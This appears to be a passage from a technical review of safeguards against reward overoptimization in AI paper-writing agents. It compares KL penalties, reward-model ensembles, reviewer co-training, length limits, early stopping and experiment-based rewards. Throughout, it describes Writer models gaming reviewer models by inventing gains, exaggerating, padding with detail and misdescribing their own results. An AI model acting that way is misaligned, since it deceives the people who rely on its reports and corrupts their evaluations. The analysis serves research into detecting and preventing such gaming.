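The penalty weight β is harder to set for papers than for chat answers. At the optimum, the penalty can't exceed the gain in score, because otherwise the Writer would do better by not changing. A Writer that starts at a score of 5.12 can gain at most 4.88 points. With β = 0.5, it can therefore move at most 9.8 nats from its starting point, or 0.00035 nats per token in a 28,000-token paper. If the developers average the penalty over tokens instead of summing it, the penalty becomes 28,000 times weaker at the same β. A value copied from a chat model could therefore either keep the Writer from changing much or hardly restrain it.

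CycleResearcher's loss has no such penalty, because Weng and colleagues chose SimPO, which has no reference model, to save computation.

The GRPO objective that Tong and colleagues use for Scientific Thinker does include the penalty, subtracting β times the KL divergence from a reference model. GRPO also clips each update, so changing an idea's probability by more than a set ratio in a single update doesn't improve the objective further. The reward is a win rate that the method rescales within each group, so β isn't the number of score points subtracted per unit of divergence. The paper's main comparisons vary the judge and the size of the Writer, so the penalty's contribution is unknown.

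Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty by repeating their reinforcement-learning runs with penalties of different strengths. At a given KL divergence of the writing model from its starting point, the gold score was the same with a strong penalty, a weak one or none. A penalty made the gold score level off earlier, but stopping training sooner could do the same. It also left a larger gap between the reward model's score and the gold score, so the team switched it off for their other experiments. They caution that the result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

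Even without an explicit penalty for moving away from the original model, PPO keeps the writing model close to a recent version of itself. Gao and colleagues found that this built-in limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, but they don't know why.

Goel and colleagues got better research plans by dropping the penalty. With a 4-billion-parameter (4B) Writer and a 30B grader, Claude-4-Sonnet graded the plans as satisfying 23.3% of criteria with the penalty and 29.7% without it. This fits Gao and colleagues' account if the penalty had in effect stopped the Writer's training before it reached its best point. Goel's team also read plans from both versions to look for exploitation, and found more specific details and fewer unsupported claims in the plans written without the penalty. This is only partly reassuring, because they suspect that superfluous detail misled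 the grader later in their main run.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) later reported a more favorable result for the KL penalty. When combined with several reward models, a small penalty prevented overoptimization without reducing quality. I know of no test of several reward models on a paper-writing agent, with or without the penalty.

### The likelihood term

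CycleResearcher's likelihood term makes the Writer more likely to produce preferred drafts. Each preferred draft is the best of three written by the previous version of the Writer, so the term pulls the Writer towards text it could already produce.

That target is 0.43 nats from the previous version, according to the formula for best-of-n selection (ln 3 − 2/3). The best of three draws is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so reaching the target would raise the average score by about 0.56 points.

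But the target rises as the Writer improves. If the Writer reached the target in the first round, its drafts would already match the best of three from the original Writer, so the preferred drafts in the second round would amount to the best of nine. Four rounds would amount to the best of 81, and five to the best of 243. The likelihood term would therefore have allowed a much larger gain than CycleResearcher's 0.24 points.

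Weng and colleagues' ablation shows that the likelihood term is needed to keep the text coherent, and it is the only safeguard that has been tested directly on a paper-writing agent. Preventing broken text is easier than preventing exploitation because CycleReviewer gives repetitive text a low score, so such text rarely ends up in a preferred draft and becomes less likely. But a draft that exaggerates convincingly gets a high score, and the likelihood term then makes every exaggerated sentence in it more likely.

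### Several reviewer models

With a single reviewer model, the Writer has one set of mistakes to learn. An ensemble of separately trained models can make this harder, depending on how the developers combine the scores:

- **Mean:** the average of all the scores.
- **Worst case:** the lowest score.
- **Variance-penalized:** the average minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets how much disagreement counts against a draft.

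Suppose four reviewer models score two drafts, and λ is 0.5:

| | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 5.8, 6.0, 6.0, 6.2 | 6.00 | 5.8 | 5.99 |
| Draft B | 5.5, 5.5, 5.6, 8.4 | 6.25 | 5.5 | 5.48 |

Draft B has a feature that only the fourth model scores highly. The mean still ranks B first, while the other two rules rank A first. These two more cautious rules also put an unusual draft at a disadvantage when only one model scores it correctly.

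Coste and colleagues tested all three rules in a setup like Gao and colleagues'. Their ensemble members learned from the same data and differed only in their random starting points. For best-of-n selection, the worst-case and variance-penalized rules practically eliminated overoptimization and improved quality by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, these rules reduced overoptimization but needed the small KL penalty to prevent it completely. The results held when the team reversed a quarter of the preference labels.

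Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* They trained models for tasks such as summarization and found that reward models with similar accuracy on ordinary test data could score an optimized model's outputs very differently. Ensembles of reward models helped more when the members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. But the trained models still exploited every ensemble to some extent because all its members made similar mistakes.

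How much averaging helps depends on this similarity. If n reviewer models have errors with variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is:

σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Averaging four reviewers leaves 85% of the error variance when the correlation between their errors is 0.8, and 40% when it is 0.2. A typical error of 0.9 points falls to 0.83 in the first case and 0.57 in the second. Adding more reviewers hardly helps when the correlation is 0.8, because the remaining variance can't fall below 80%. Two reviewers with a correlation of 0.2 leave 60%, so they do better than any number of reviewers with a correlation of 0.8.

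The formula leaves out errors that all the models make in the same direction, such as grading too leniently. Averaging doesn't reduce these errors. Mahmoud and colleagues compared possible judges with a panel of stronger models and found that Qwen3-30B-A3B credited medical answers with criteria that the panel rejected in 37.1% of cases, and made the opposite mistake in only 1.0%. Goel and colleagues, whose grader is a closely related model, had also noticed that models of this size grade too leniently, and they made theirs stricter by telling it to list a plan's weaknesses before grading.

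A stronger judge may still make the same kinds of mistakes as a weaker one. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted about 53,000 wrongly credited criteria into three groups. In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of the criterion. In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the answer left unstated, and in 29.4% it accepted a related but different point. Their weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. This suggests that adding a second language model may leave many weaknesses in place, though it doesn't prove that the two judges failed on the same answers. When scoring a paper, a judge making the first kind of mistake could give full credit for an ablation study that tests only one of the method's two new parts.

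One model writes all the reviews in CycleReviewer's simulated panel, so the panel can't replace an ensemble. Using the lowest simulated score as a worst case wouldn't help much. When Weng and colleagues picked the best of 100 drafts, the average lowest score rose by 2.49 points and the average highest score by 1.30. The simulated reviewers therefore agreed more about the selected papers, and a variance penalty would have been smaller for those papers, making them look especially safe.

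Li, Jing and colleagues trained three reviewer models, one each for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness. These models aren't an ensemble in this sense either, because each measures a different quality and so can't correct the others' mistakes.

Weng and colleagues suggest two safeguards for future work: ensembles of reviewer models, and adversarial training, in which developers find drafts that the reviewer model scores too highly and train it to score them lower. They could have averaged the scores of their two existing reviewer models, but both use the same base model and data from the same conference, so their errors are probably highly correlated. Using the second model in the reward would also have left no separate reviewer model for testing the Writer. No one seems to have trained a paper writer on an ensemble yet.

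### Updating the reviewer model

Weng and colleagues propose updating CycleReviewer along with the Writer, but they don't say where its new training labels would come from.

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, found a way to do this for chat models without new human labels. It works as follows:

1. The chat model writes five answers to each prompt. The reward model picks the best and the worst, and the chat model trains on these pairs with DPO.
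2. The team saves a version of the chat model every 50 steps. The reward model compares each version's answers with the previous model's on 2,000 prompts, and the team keeps the version with the highest win rate. If no version wins at least 60% of the time, training stops.
3. The previous and the new chat model answer the same prompts. The new answer counts as the better one in each pair.
4. The team removes pairs in which the reward model strongly prefers the old answer. The reward model then trains on the remaining pairs, mixed with preference pairs from step 1.
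5. The chat model trains again, this time with the updated reward model.

Shi and colleagues tested this with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. On AlpacaEval-2, GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a fixed set of answers, and the score corrects for length. The model's win rate rose from 23.1% to 54.1%. Three iterations of DPO with a frozen reward model reached 47.2%, although DPO used more data to train the chat model. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder technical questions, this method reached 38.4% and DPO reached 34.7%.

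The reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, also rose from 84.7% to 87.0%. A different chat model reached a win rate of 46.8% when trained with the updated reward model, compared with 42.0% when trained with the original.

However, the whole gain on RewardBench comes from one of its four categories:

| | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
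|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| After two updates | 98.2 | 66.3 | 87.8 | 95.7 |

Shi and colleagues think reasoning improved most because the chat model was already better at it, so comparing its old and new answers gave more reliable training pairs. Such comparisons may be less reliable for papers, because judging a paper involves some reasoning but much of it is open-ended, and the Writer is not yet good at the parts that matter most.

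The method depends on the assumption in step 3 that the new answers are better. Suppose the Writer used to invent gains of 3% over competing methods and has learned to invent gains of 6%. The new drafts would count as better, and the reviewer model would learn to reward large gains even more. The filter in step 4 wouldn't catch this, because it relies on the same reviewer model, which already gives the invented gains high scores. The win rate in step 2 has the same weakness. Both models could then get worse while every internal measure improved.

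Labels that rank new drafts above old ones could be unreliable, judging by CycleResearcher's results. Its average score rose by 0.24 points, while the scores of individual drafts vary by about 0.66. If the spread was the same before and after training, CycleReviewer would score a new draft above an old one only about 60% of the time. The other 40% of labels would contradict the reviewer score, which may also be wrong.

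Shi and colleagues ran a second round, in which both models improved again. To avoid overfitting, they restarted from the original models and used the improved ones only to produce training data. They still warn that overoptimization may occur if iterations continue without limit. Basing updates on new human ratings of the Writer's latest drafts would be safer, even if there were only enough ratings to check the automatic labels. No one has reported testing either approach on a paper writer.

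### Length limits

Goel and colleagues limited plans to 750 words, which kept them short but didn't stop the Writer from filling them with unnecessary detail. The limit was easy to meet, since the untrained model followed the required format in over 99% of cases.

CycleResearcher had no comparable limit, since cutting long drafts for training didn't lower their scores. SimPO's division by length doesn't provide one either, because if CycleReviewer gives longer papers higher scores, longer papers will still be the preferred example in more pairs.

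Rafailov and colleagues tested a length correction in the training loss on a summarization task. It changed how the win rate varied with KL divergence, but it didn't reduce overoptimization and might have made it worse. They also found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. An agent that can no longer raise its score through length can exploit another feature instead, so a length limit probably works best alongside a check on the paper's content.

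Such a check would have been useful in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, where answers became much longer during training and contained more factual claims, including more incorrect ones. A paper-writing agent under a page limit could similarly replace explanation with more claims. No one has tested this on whole papers.

### Stopping early

Since Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty works like early stopping, it may be simpler to stop training when scores from a reference judge stop improving. Goel and colleagues did this, using Claude-4-Sonnet's scores to choose the checkpoint from step 100. Theirs is the only such test on a research writer, and it used short plans.

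The choice of reference judgment matters greatly. Shi and colleagues also saved several versions of their chat model, but used the reward model itself to pick the best. This can detect a version that has broken down, but a version that exploits the reward model would be more likely to be chosen.

A reference judgment also becomes less independent when developers use it to choose which version to keep. If ten versions are equally good and their reference scores differ only by chance, the highest score will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. The developers therefore need another judge for the final evaluation. Goel and colleagues used human experts for this.

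Goel and colleagues could use a stronger model as a reference because their Writer was fairly small. They point out that developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to use and would need human experts instead. Having experts review papers would be very expensive, since detecting a difference of 0.24 points between two versions takes hundreds of reviews. Experts could realistically compare a few widely spaced versions, and automatic judges could compare the versions in between.

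Mahmoud and colleagues' signal doesn't use an external judge. They show the trained model a prompt's rubric, sample ten answers, and compare how likely the model is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The closer the two likelihoods, the more the model has absorbed the rubric's criteria. Within each of their four main runs, this measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97.

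Developers could apply this measure to papers by extracting rubrics from the papers that CycleResearcher's reference lists came from, as Goel and colleagues did for plans. The measure would still miss problems that the rubrics leave out, and in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments such problems were serious even with a strong judge.

### Rewards from executed experiments

The safeguards so far all leave the Writer free to invent its results. Tying the reward to executed experiments would change that. A coding agent would run each proposed experiment, and the reviewer model would score only papers the Writer had completed using the measured results.

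Weng and colleagues describe how CycleResearcher can write an experimental design in a machine-readable format, which AI Scientist can then turn into code. They used this approach only for the grokking example.

Using it in training would be expensive. If every experiment takes about $20 and six GPU-hours, as in that example, one round of training with 4,152 drafts would take about $83,000 and 25,000 GPU-hours. Running experiments only for the two drafts in each pair would cut this by a third, but the reviewer model would then have to choose the pairs without any results. A cheaper option is to train mostly on plans and run experiments for a small sample, which would at least show whether high-scoring plans tend to work.

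Running the code doesn't guarantee that the paper reports the results accurately. CycleResearcher described its own tables incorrectly in the published example, and a Writer could also learn to report only its favorable results. A program could catch some of these problems by checking every number in the paper against the experiment's log, and it could lower the reward for any mismatch or missing result. It couldn't detect whether the Writer had chosen a weak competing method to beat, so the reviewer model would still have to judge the experiment's design.

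The reward also shouldn't depend only on whether the method succeeds. A Writer rewarded for positive results would learn to propose small, safe changes to methods that already work, and a well-designed experiment with a negative result would count as a failure. Scoring the design before the run and the accuracy of the report afterwards would avoid this, but the design score would again rely on the reviewer model.

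Rewards based on checking answers with a program have produced large improvements in mathematics and programming. Goel and colleagues chose not to use them for research plans because most research has no environment where plans can be tested automatically. Simulating medical research accurately isn't feasible, for example, and they argue that trial and error in the real world would waste resources and raise ethical problems, especially early in training, when many plans are flawed. They also note that current agents struggle to carry out machine-learning research, so a low reward might reflect a bug in the agent's code rather than a bad plan.

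No published system seems to have trained a paper-writing agent on executed experiments. Machine learning would be the easiest field to try this in, because its experiments already run on computers.
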